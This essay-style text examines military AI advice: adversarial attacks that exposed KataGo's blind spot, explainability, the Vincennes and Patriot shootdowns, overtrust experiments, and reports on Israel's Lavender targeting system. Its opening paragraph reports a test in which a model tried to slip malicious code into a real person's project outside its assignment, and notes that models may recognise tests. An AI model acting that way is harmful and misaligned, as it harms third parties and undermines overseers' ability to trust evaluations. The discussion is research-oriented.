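Test results can also mislead when a system recognises that it is in a test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026, during which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real person's software project. In the full technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to a target outside its assignment in 60 per cent of runs, and the newer Mythos 5.1 did so in only 0.3 per cent. But Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its conduct in just 2 per cent of runs, and newer Anthropic models considered this much more often. The researchers therefore cannot say how much of the improvement would carry over to real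 use. Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32 per cent of runs, but it stated in 89 per cent that its tools' results were fabricated, so it might behave better when it believes the targets are real. These tests measured whether models stayed within their limits, not how well they planned, and the evidence of awareness comes from the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect their actual reasoning. Still, a planning system that recognises an exercise might take more care over civilians in it than it would in a war.

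### Are commanders any harder to fool?

Dummy tanks and false radio messages fooled human commanders long before armies had planning software. An army should therefore ask whether the enemy can deceive the system more often than it can deceive the staff. If the same trick would also have fooled the staff, the system's error is no reason to prefer the staff's plan.

The Go results show that people and software can fail in different places. The attacker that beat KataGo lost to amateurs, so even a modest human player would have done better against it than KataGo did. Rankings from ordinary games, in which KataGo is far ahead, did not predict this. A headquarters may benefit if its staff and software also fail in different places, provided the officers keep enough skill and confidence to object.

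An army may also run identical software in every headquarters, so a trick that works once can work everywhere until someone fixes the software. Officers share training and habits, but they are not exact copies of one another. Using several different systems might not solve this problem. Hill and Blair proposed trusting a plan when independently developed systems agree on it, but the ring worked against Go programs from several developers, perhaps because similar training methods gave them similar blind spots. The unmodified attacker won few of its games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, however, which suggests that a second system would still catch some attacks.

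### Attacking the system before the enemy does

Those who would accept a system because it has tested well can reply that the Go experiments were also tests. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before a program designed to attack it found them. An army could also hire people to attack its planning system and include their results in the record that a commander sees.

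Such a record would be much more useful than an average from ordinary exercises, but it has to include what the attackers had to work with. "No opponent found a weakness" means little if the opponents had two days and no copy of the system. Unlike a successful attack, which proves that a weakness exists, a failed one may only show that the attacker was poor. In the nine rounds of Go training, some defenders looked strong only because their attackers had got stuck, and the last attacker beat every one of them.

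Finding attacks can also take a lot of computing. In those nine rounds, it took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Researchers are working on methods that need less. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one, MADRID, which searches for situations in which game-playing agents fail and doesn't need to train a new opponent first. Tseng and colleagues also found that blocking a known attack takes little computing, so with enough different attacks to train on, developers might eventually remove the weaknesses.

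This kind of testing is easier in Go than in war, because the rules of Go are fixed and a program can play thousands of games and get the result of each one. A simulated enemy in war can use only the tactics the simulation allows. Armies also have to want such testing and pay for it. According to the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, the Pentagon has sharply cut its agency-wide efforts to test and evaluate major weapons systems.

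### Can surprise protect a system?

The philosopher Simpson sees unpredictability as one of the main benefits of military AI. On this view, the strangeness that worries the commander also protects the brigade, because an enemy who cannot guess where the brigade will cross the river cannot prepare an ambush there.

Surprising moves help against an enemy who has to guess them. KataGo's moves can surprise a professional, but the attacker had a copy of its network and could use it to predict the replies. A system can therefore be mysterious to the commander who relies on it, yet fairly predictable to an enemy who has captured it and could exploit its reasoning.

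Keeping the system secret, updating it often and varying its choices at random would all make it harder to predict. Wang and colleagues suggest that training methods from poker and other games might also produce programs that are harder to exploit. But varying choices at random in war means that a commander sometimes uses the second-best plan, which puts the soldiers who carry it out at extra risk.

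### Would an explanation have exposed the ring?

KataGo's history suggests that attacking the program, rather than explaining it, exposed its weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years to analyse games without exploiting the weakness. Wang and colleagues looked inside the network for a cause only after their attacking program had found the ring. They compared the network's activity on a ring position and on a position that differed by one stone. The activity was fairly similar up to the 25th layer, then differed sharply in a few parts of the 26th. Training against the attack changed the same parts of the network.

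This was the start of a mechanistic explanation, and it may help developers repair the fault. But the researchers needed a ring position to make the comparison, and without the attack they would have had little reason to examine one among Go's roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions.

If KataGo had justified a move during a game by reporting that its ring of stones was safe, a player could have looked at the board and seen that it was not. KataGo could feasibly produce such a report because it already learns to predict which player will own each point, although it does not use those predictions to choose its moves. The report could have revealed the error once the ring was on the board, but it would not have led anyone to search for rings beforehand.

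Inspecting a model can sometimes reveal a fault before anyone exploits it, as it did with the asthma patients, but that model was small and doctors could recognise the error on sight. Explanations of more complex systems may be least dependable when conditions change. In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025) favour more transparent systems but warn that explainability often degrades when the data shift, even for object detection. An explanation tool that works well on ordinary images therefore needs adversarial testing as much as the system it explains does.

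A partial view of a model's workings can also help an attacker find its failures, instead of reassuring a user that there are none. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes an attacker that plays a board game against a model. The attacker uses a tool to read the model's internal picture of the board, then chooses the legal move that makes this picture as wrong as possible.

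The commander at the river has no time to train a program to beat the system, but the staff can check which reports the recommendation depends on and which of those the enemy could have staged. If they remove the reports of guns near the ford and the system then recommends crossing there, a patrol should find out whether the guns are real before the brigade moves.

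## Whether explanations help operators catch mistakes

People who want military software to explain itself usually assume that an explanation would let somebody stop a wrong recommendation in time. A brigade staff with a free afternoon can send a patrol to check a report, but the crew of a warship or a missile battery may have less than a minute. Two air-defence disasters are a useful test of the assumption because neither involved a neural network. People died in both, even though engineers could have explained how the software worked.

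### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airlines and Iran's air force. Seven minutes later the ship shot down the Airbus with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar, displays and weapons control, recorded what its sensors detected and which buttons the crew pressed. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that the recordings showed an airliner climbing steadily inside its assigned air corridor and transmitting the code the airport's tower had given it.

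The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them. The mistake began about three minutes after the airliner took off, when a console briefly showed a military identification code that the crew associated with F-14s. The operator had pointed the code reader at the airport, and it did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew away, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The code never appeared again, but by then the crew were calling the airliner an F-14.

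Captain Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 nautical miles, but he held off because the ship had picked up none of the electronic emissions he would expect from an attacker. The aircraft still did not answer repeated radio warnings. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, a sailor began reporting that it was losing height, although his own console showed it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him, and later said he had trusted people he knew to be reliable. The captain was watching the gunboats on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time. He decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

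The captain of the USS Vincennes needed to know that the F-14 code had appeared only once, on a reader pointed at the airport, and that the aircraft was climbing, which anyone at the right console could have checked. An account of how Aegis processed radar signals would not have helped him.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, thought that the report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that this one report was decisive, because even a climbing aircraft was low enough to attack. Crowe also argued that even without the F-14 label, the crew would have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". That is plausible, but the captain had already held fire once for lack of confirming evidence, and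 a report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him wait again. Crowe himself wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised changes to the displays.

Later writers have drawn opposite lessons from the case, and the official investigation does not fully support either. Wood quotes a description of the crew as overconfident in the system's abilities. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. Crowe wrote that Aegis had never been able to identify types of aircraft, and that this was "still a matter for human judgment". The sensor data were accurate, but the crew relied on what their colleagues were saying. Rear Admiral William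 Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The crew misread a rising altitude, so they could also have misread an explanation.

### Two aircraft taken for missiles

On the Vincennes, people misread good data, but during the 2003 invasion of Iraq the software of the U.S. Army's Patriot air-defence system misclassified friendly aircraft. On 23 March it classified a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They tried to identify the jet electronically, got no reply, and shot it down in self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Ten days later Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant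 Nathan White, a U.S. Navy pilot, after the system misclassified his F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the Tornado, which found that the jet's flight path had met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Army had trained the crew to recognise generic threats but not false alarms, and the battery lacked communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

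An accurate explanation could have made this mistake more likely. If the screen had listed the features of the flight path that matched an anti-radiation missile, every item would have been true, and the crew would have had more reason to fire. A list of friendly aircraft due to land, or information on how often this classification was wrong, would have helped them more.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and counted nine ballistic missile attacks and some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights during the campaign. With so few real missiles, even a low error rate can make a large share of alarms false. If the software had detected all nine missiles and mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms, and about three in ten of its alarms would have been wrong. If it had mistaken one flight in 1,000,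 it would have been right about 99.9 per cent of friendly flights but raised 41 false alarms, and a crew would have been wrong to believe about eight in ten of its alarms.

The board also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, which would leave no time for discussion, but not for skies full of friendly aircraft. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control.

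Operators given more control may not use it well. Kahn and colleagues cite a review finding that people accept more wrong advice from automation that is consistently accurate than from automation whose accuracy varies. A good record can therefore make users less likely to notice when the system is wrong.

### The handler and the dog

Wood argues that the Vincennes disaster was a failure of teamwork between people and machines, and that better communication would have prevented it. On this view, an army should worry more about whether operators know a system well than about whether the system can explain itself.

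Wood's model is a soldier who works with a combat assault dog. The handler cannot inspect the dog's mind, but after long training together can usually tell whether it will obey. Wood also describes a pet dog, Buddy, who has at least six kinds of sniffing, including one for when he thinks there might be food and one for when he knows there is. Wood could tell a stranger that the second kind is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know what to compare it with. An animal psychologist might understand more about why dogs sniff and still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do next.

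Wood still wants explanations for engineers, and the aftermath of the Vincennes disaster suggests that explanations can help investigators too. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* describes how Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal corridor, and how Fogarty's report corrected both claims. The investigators had the recordings and weeks to study them.

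During a fight, an operator may not have time to read a full explanation, and a short one may leave out the factor that matters. Some explanations are also misleading. Wood cites an example from Rudin in which two heat maps show the parts of a photograph of a dog that a network used. The maps look almost the same, but one is meant to explain why the animal might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute. A user who saw only the husky map might think the network was reasoning sensibly.

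Wood also worries that explainability will become a "check box". An army might approve a system because it gives explanations, then hand it to operators who barely know it or who trained on a different one. The danger is realistic because a procurement official can easily confirm that a screen displays reasons, while finding out whether a crew can predict when the system will fail takes much longer.

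Wood's *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) recommends that handlers gain this familiarity by working with a system while developers are still training it, so that they learn what data it uses and see the mistakes it makes. Wood also advises them to try to trick or break the system, and later to help the technicians who repair it. Attacking the system is the most valuable of these steps, as the discovery of KataGo's weakness showed.

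Wood acknowledges that AI differs from a dog in important ways. A dog may fail because it is frightened, while an AI system may fail because somebody has corrupted its data. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines meant to be expendable. One bomb-disposal soldier reportedly ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot.

In a footnote, Wood concedes that explanations might help a handler who already knows the system well. They might also give the handler a false sense of security, and Wood thinks only experiments can settle which effect is stronger.

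### Can a commander become a handler?

Dog handlers learn through repetition. A dog may search hundreds of vehicles in training, and its handler finds out each time whether it missed any explosives. The crew of an air-defence gun can get similar practice against target drones. Commanders have far fewer chances to learn how planning software behaves in major operations.

In the earlier example of 200 exercise decisions, the system surprised the commander only ten times, which gave the commander very little practice in judging its strangest advice. Officers also move to new posts and developers update their software, so a commander may have to start again with a system that behaves differently.

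Wood could reply that good handlers know their experience does not carry over to unfamiliar conditions and are more careful there. That caution makes sense for someone deciding whether to release a dog or fire a weapon, because holding back is often safer. But a commander who always held back in unfamiliar conditions would reject brilliant plans along with bad ones.

Familiarity with an adviser may not make people harder to sway, either. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 U.S. military cadets worked for three months with an adviser, a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. The cadets then had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Saving all the civilians would mean about six million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers about four million.

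The cadets first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended minimising total deaths, and 30 of the 62 changed their answers. When the adviser gave the opposite advice, to minimise civilian deaths, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. The robot was about as influential as the human. After the first recommendation, 20 of the 41 cadets advised by the robot changed their answers, as did 10 of the 21 advised by the human.

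The study could not measure whether cadets caught mistakes, because the dilemma had no correct answer. It also had no comparison group new to the adviser. But even after working with the adviser for three months, many cadets followed its advice first in one direction and then in the other.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Other experiments have used tasks with right answers. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to imagine controlling an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. They could then change their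 answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 adults online |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes. Even so, when it disagreed with them in the second experiment, they went against their first judgement about two-thirds of the time when deciding whether to kill. They were somewhat less likely to change their minds when they had first identified the target as a civilian, which suggests a reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

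Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, but participants had little chance to discover that the advice was worthless. They never learned which answers were right, so their only clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. If a person is right with probability a and an adviser with probability b, and their mistakes are unrelated, then

chance of disagreement = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b

A participant who was right 72 per cent of the time would disagree with a 90 per cent accurate adviser in about four rounds out of 12, and with an adviser that guessed at random in about six. Nobody could reliably detect that difference in a single session. They would need roughly 45 rounds to have a good chance of noticing it. A commander who never learns the outcomes faces the same problem and has far fewer decisions to judge from.

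Participants also could not check the robot's advice, because the symbol had disappeared by the time they had to decide. The experiments did not test whether an explanation would have helped, and they did not use a military sample.

### Cadets who could check for themselves

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 U.S. Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had to decide within seconds, from an aircraft's wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from what they believed was either an AI system or a human analyst. Some read that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, and others that its testing was still under way.

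The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, compared with 4.6 per cent when it had not. For the public, the figures were almost the same, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Giving more weight to a well-tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and the cadets could not check the claim about testing. A manufacturer's false claim might have influenced them in the same way.

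The cadets were also better at rejecting bad advice. After adjusting for differences such as performance in practice rounds, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the AI's wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. Military training may have contributed, but the study cannot show that it did, because the researchers had surveyed the public three years earlier and the cadets already knew more about AI.

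In the 516 cases that Kahn and colleagues analysed, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 20 times but rejected correct advice 229 times. They may have been confident in their own answers rather than suspicious of the AI. Either way, training officers only to resist bad advice would address the less common mistake.

These results come from the easier rounds, in which participants could compare all the relevant features of the aircraft with a guide. People in the drone experiments had to rely on memory, which may partly explain why they followed wrong advice far more often, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure. Neither Kahn and colleagues nor Tossell and colleagues varied whether the adviser explained its advice, so these military experiments do not answer Wood's question.

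### Explanations that people can check

Civilian research gives some idea of what explanations do. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which an AI system disagreed with a person's first choice. Among people with no previous experience of AI, those who read a written explanation switched to the AI's answer 76.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 73.3 per cent of the time when it was wrong, so they rejected about 23 per cent of the right suggestions and 27 per cent of the wrong ones. The explanation made people more willing to accept advice but hardly helped them tell good advice from bad. The hypothetical explanation in the earlier calculation was far more helpful, leading the commander to reject half of the wrong proposals and only a tenth of the right ones.

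Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld offered a reason for such results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). After reviewing earlier experiments, they argued that explanations improve decisions mainly when they let people verify the answer. If software draws a route through a maze, for example, anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall, without knowing how the software found the route. But if software predicts that someone will repay a loan and lists the factors behind its prediction, the reader has no comparable way to check the answer. Fok and Weld also warned that most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever form the explanation takes.

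Guo and colleagues reached a compatible result with chest X-rays. They calculated how much four kinds of explanation could help an ideal reasoner decide whether a patient needed an invasive test. Showing examples of similar patients was more informative than highlighting the features behind a prediction. But even the best explanation contained much less useful information than the patient's data, so a doctor would still have to examine the X-ray.

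Problems with verification also explain much of what went wrong in the air-defence cases. The adviser on the Vincennes could have checked the altitude by glancing at his console, and a symbol on the captain's screen would have made the check even easier. The Patriot crew could confirm that the Tornado was flying like a missile, but they needed independent evidence of what it was, and they had neither the communications nor the time to get it.

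Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best designs encourage users to check an AI's output independently, while simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a set period before they see the advice, which reduced overreliance in an experiment on planning healthy meals. A brigade staff could easily do this, but a crew with a minute to act would not have time.

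The commander deciding whether to send a tank into the town has time for some checks. A drone can test a report that the streets are empty, but until the tank goes in, nobody can verify a claim that the enemy will be too surprised to react.

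## Lavender and target lists accepted after an accuracy check

An officer with thousands of names to approve has little time to check each one. According to Israeli intelligence officers, their army dealt with this problem in Gaza in 2023 by checking a sample of the names chosen by an AI system called Lavender. They said about 90 per cent were right, and the army then let officers adopt the system's lists without asking why it had chosen anyone. The Israeli military (IDF) denies using Lavender this way. If the officers' account is true, this is the closest reported case of an army accepting measured accuracy in place of reasons.

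### What the officers described

In *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, Abraham (2024) reported the accounts of six intelligence officers who had worked with AI-generated targets during the war. They said Lavender marked suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

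According to the +972 report, Lavender was at first only an auxiliary tool. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that the system was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then gave officers sweeping permission to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to examine why the system had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence.

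One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was a man. Common Dreams quotes an officer who felt he had "zero added value as a human". Permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of the harm to civilians. The officers said the army usually attacked people at home, often at night with their families present, because they were easier to find there.

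At 20 seconds each, one person could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour each, the check would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 working days for a hundred analysts. Checking every name more closely would therefore have been slow but possible, and the army needed to do so only for people it was about to attack.

### From known militants to a score

In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal researcher Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe the scoring as they understand it. Everyone in Gaza gets a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to a militant group or be close to one. The army sets a threshold, and people who score above it become targets. The data behind the scores include phone locations, communications, payments, movements and family ties.

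Rehak describes the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with a few people whom the army has confirmed as militants. Everyone else is unlabelled and may be a militant or a civilian. The software looks for patterns that distinguish the confirmed militants, then gives higher scores to people who resemble them.

It is hard to turn this resemblance into a probability. For people who share a given pattern, one simple method is

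share who are militants = share who are confirmed militants ÷ c

where c is the share of all militants whom the army has confirmed. Suppose that 5 per cent of the people with a certain pattern of calls are confirmed militants. If the army has confirmed one militant in ten, half of the people with that pattern are militants. If it has confirmed one in four, only a fifth are. The army can only estimate c, and the method assumes that the militants it knows about are typical of the rest. Nobody can therefore work out such a system's accuracy from its scores alone, and somebody has to check a sample of names by other means.

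### The Israeli military's account

In a public description of its data tools, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) gives a much more modest account of Lavender. It describes a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. The IDF says that a trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike. Data tools may not be the sole basis for choosing a target, "regardless of how accurate they are". Under these rules, a 90 per cent success rate would not have allowed anyone to adopt a list without examining it.

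In its statement to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. That contradicts the account that Lavender gave everyone in Gaza a score. Much of the rest of the denial is about what the rules require, while the officers described what people did in the first weeks of the war, so both could be partly true. Neither statement mentions the reported check of several hundred names.

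An IDF spokesman said that the database was meant to aid human analysis, not replace it. A report carried by SpaceWar questioned the distinction, because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a database of supposed members would in effect be a list of potential targets. The IDF can answer that a name in the database only starts an investigation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compared the two accounts and found them partly consistent, with the main uncertainty being how much vetting followed the machine's initial screening.

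### What later reporting has added

The Guardian published a similar account, and Ynet's summary of it includes the random sample and the 90 per cent accuracy figure. However, +972 had shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's report is not independent confirmation.

A December 2024 New York Times investigation provides better evidence. According to the reply from the IDF (2025), three of the more than one hundred people the newspaper interviewed said that some units treated a person as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed them. The IDF said that it knew of no such cases, that they would breach its protocols, and that the officers might not have known about later checks. It also pointed out that the newspaper had not presented the practice as a general trend. The three accounts support the claim that some units skipped a second look,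 but not that the whole army did.

In September 2026 Yuval Abraham, who wrote the +972 report, and Rachel Szor released the documentary *NAZA*. According to +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’*, it is based on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026) reports that the officers described an AI-assisted system that found targets using data from thousands of hacked phones. The film adds witnesses, but Abraham gathered their testimony too.

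The IDF rejected the film's account, stating that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike" (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, 2026). A military official told i24NEWS (*IDF*, 2026) that targeting has seven stages and that the interviewees had served only in the first. The IDF also complained that the film cited no directives or records and gave no dates or places for the strikes it described (i24NEWS, *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts*, 2026).

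These are fair reasons for caution about claims covering the whole process, since an officer who approved names in the first stage might not know how many mistakes someone caught later. They are weaker reasons to doubt claims about the first stage, because that officer would know how long approval took.

Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the competing claims without access to the systems. The 90 per cent figure still depends on the testimony of anonymous officers.

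### What 90 per cent would mean

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the system had wrongly marked 3,700 people. Even that number is uncertain, because it comes from a sample. If the sample contained 300 names, the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points either way. The true accuracy could then be anywhere from about 86.6 to 93.4 per cent, and the number of people wrongly marked anywhere from about 2,400 to 5,000.

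The system could also have been much less accurate for one group than it was on average. Suppose, to invent an example, that 30 of the 300 people scored just above the threshold, and that the system misidentified 15 of them and 15 of the other 270. Its overall accuracy would still be 90 per cent, but an officer who approved names near the threshold would be right only half the time. With only 30 such cases in the sample, the true error rate for this group could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

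The army could change the accuracy rate by moving the threshold, without changing the software. If it lowered the threshold and added 10,000 people, half of them militants, accuracy would fall from 90 to about 81 per cent and the number of wrong names would rise from 3,700 to 8,700. A success rate for a list of names therefore means little without the threshold that produced the list.

### Who decided which names were right?

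London's conditions for relying on a black box, from testing it on the exact task to auditing it in use, all require knowing the right answers. Pathologists in the Swedish breast-screening trial found them by examining tissue, whereas in the reported check of Lavender, intelligence staff judged whether the names were correct, presumably from information the army already held.

If the staff relied on the same phone records and contacts as the software, they would tend to repeat its mistakes, and the 90 per cent figure would partly measure how often they agreed with the software. They probably also knew that Lavender had marked everyone in the sample, which could have swayed them.

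It is also unclear what the staff counted as a correct identification. The reported check concerned affiliation with Hamas, which governed Gaza and ran an armed wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with it in some sense, but under the IDF's own rules a person becomes a target by belonging to an organised armed group or taking a direct part in hostilities. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to militants. If the staff counted some of those people as correct identifications, the system's accuracy under the army's definition was below 90 per cent.

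### Identifying a militant and deciding to strike

Even a perfect test of affiliation would settle only part of the decision to strike. Somebody also has to establish where the person is, who is with them and whether the attack is worth the expected harm. Durán and Jongsma draw this distinction between believing an output and acting on it.

An officer quoted by Common Dreams said that if a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or "just a random man", the army would bomb that person at home with his family. The officer said that this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. Checking names against intelligence files could miss this error, because the file might be right about the phone's former owner. Checking that the target was male would also miss it if the phone had passed to a son or brother.

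Errors in the names and in the phone data compound. If 90 per cent of the names were right and, hypothetically, 95 per cent of the phones were still with the people the army thought owned them, about 86 per cent of strikes guided by those phones would be aimed at a militant. This calculation does not account for other people in the house.

The reported permission also changed the list's purpose. A list that is 90 per cent right is very useful as an auxiliary tool, because analysts can use it to decide where to look and then discard the mistakes. But if officers adopt the names without checking further, the mistakes stay on the list. London saw the same danger in the asthma case, where a hospital would have gone wrong by using the predictions for a decision nobody had validated them for.

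### Better than human analysts?

The reported check also had no comparison group. The officers gave an error rate only for Lavender, not for analysts working in the usual way. Lavender would be an improvement if those analysts are wrong about 20 per cent of names, but if they are wrong about 2 per cent, its error rate would be five times theirs. A fair test would have given Lavender and the analysts the same cases and judged both against evidence that neither had used.

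A lower error rate could still come with more deaths. Suppose analysts could produce 2,000 names in the same period, with 20 per cent of them wrong. That would be 400 mistakes, compared with Lavender's 3,700. Ben Daniel (2026) makes this point in the opinion essay *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, arguing that "accuracy is not the same as restraint". According to the essay, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. That is about three times as many per day, though the 15,000 include targets that had nothing to do with Lavender.

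The IDF objects to such comparisons. It argues that its aims in this war were much wider, and that the law of armed conflict limits neither the number of lawful strikes nor their pace. Defenders of the system could add that without it the army might have bombed just as often with less information. Ben Daniel cites a press account in which Israel's prime minister asked why the air force had not hit 5,000 targets, heard that the army did not have that many approved, and replied that it should "bring down buildings". If that was the realistic alternative, even a rough list might have spared some people. But the same account suggests that the need for approved targets was holding back the bombing, and a faster supply of names would have removed that limit. An accuracy rate cannot show whether the system increased or reduced the harm, because that depends on what the army would have done without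 it.

### After the second week

The officers described one accuracy check, about two weeks into the war. The IDF says Lavender's data are regularly updated and verified. That would help, but updating a database does not measure how often it leads to the right person.

Measuring accuracy again would have been important because the war changed the behaviour that the system reportedly used as evidence. People fled their homes, shared shelter with strangers and lost or passed on their phones. A civilian who moved repeatedly might start to resemble a militant in hiding, and a militant who suspected that his phone could identify him could hand it to someone else. A 90 per cent success rate measured in October might have been far above the true rate by December. Clinics change slowly enough for an occasional audit to detect a fall in accuracy, but in Gaza the army would have needed one every few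 days, and again whenever it moved the threshold or widened its definition of a militant.

### A bad test or a bad argument?

London would not have accepted this check as grounds for relying on Lavender. The check tested a narrower task than the one officers went on to perform, its standard of correctness was doubtful, and the officers did not describe any comparison with analysts or any repeat of the check. If their account is correct, the case counts mainly against relying on poorly established accuracy.

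The army could have run a sound test of Lavender. Each week, analysts could have judged a random mix of marked and unmarked names, without knowing which were which, using sources the software lacked. The army could have reported the results separately for each range of scores, and followed the names through to the strikes to see who was holding the phone.

Even if such a test had confirmed the 90 per cent, the threshold rule for acting on advice would make that high enough only if wrongly killing someone were less than nine times as bad as wrongly leaving a militant alone for now. It is hard to believe that the ratio is so low for a junior militant at home with his family. An officer who knows the success rate also knows that about one name in ten is wrong, but not which one, and the intelligence behind a name could sometimes reveal that. The case is therefore also a reason to keep checking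 individual names even when the average is good. To catch the mistake the officers described as most common, someone had to find out who had the phone but did not have to understand the software.

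## What the law of armed conflict requires before an attack

Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is lawful, so they have a legal duty to find out who is carrying a phone before bombing its supposed owner. These rules never mention AI, but nearly all states accept that they cover it. *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* (Sari and Evans, 2026) reports that the United Nations General Assembly affirmed this in December 2024 by 159 votes to two, with five abstentions. Lawyers disagree about what the rules require of a commander who takes advice from a black-box system.

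### The rules on attacks

The main legal text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but much of the law of armed conflict binds them as custom.

A hypothetical strike shows how the rules work together. The brigade's system recommends bombing what it identifies as an enemy tank, parked beside a block of flats near the river. It estimates a 96 per cent chance that the object is a tank and predicts that the strike would kill four civilians. The commander has an hour to decide.

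Under the rule of distinction, the commander may attack only military objectives, such as the tank, and people who are fighters or are taking a direct part in the fighting. The flats are protected unless the enemy uses them for military purposes. An attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A similar presumption covers buildings that normally have a civilian use, such as homes and schools.

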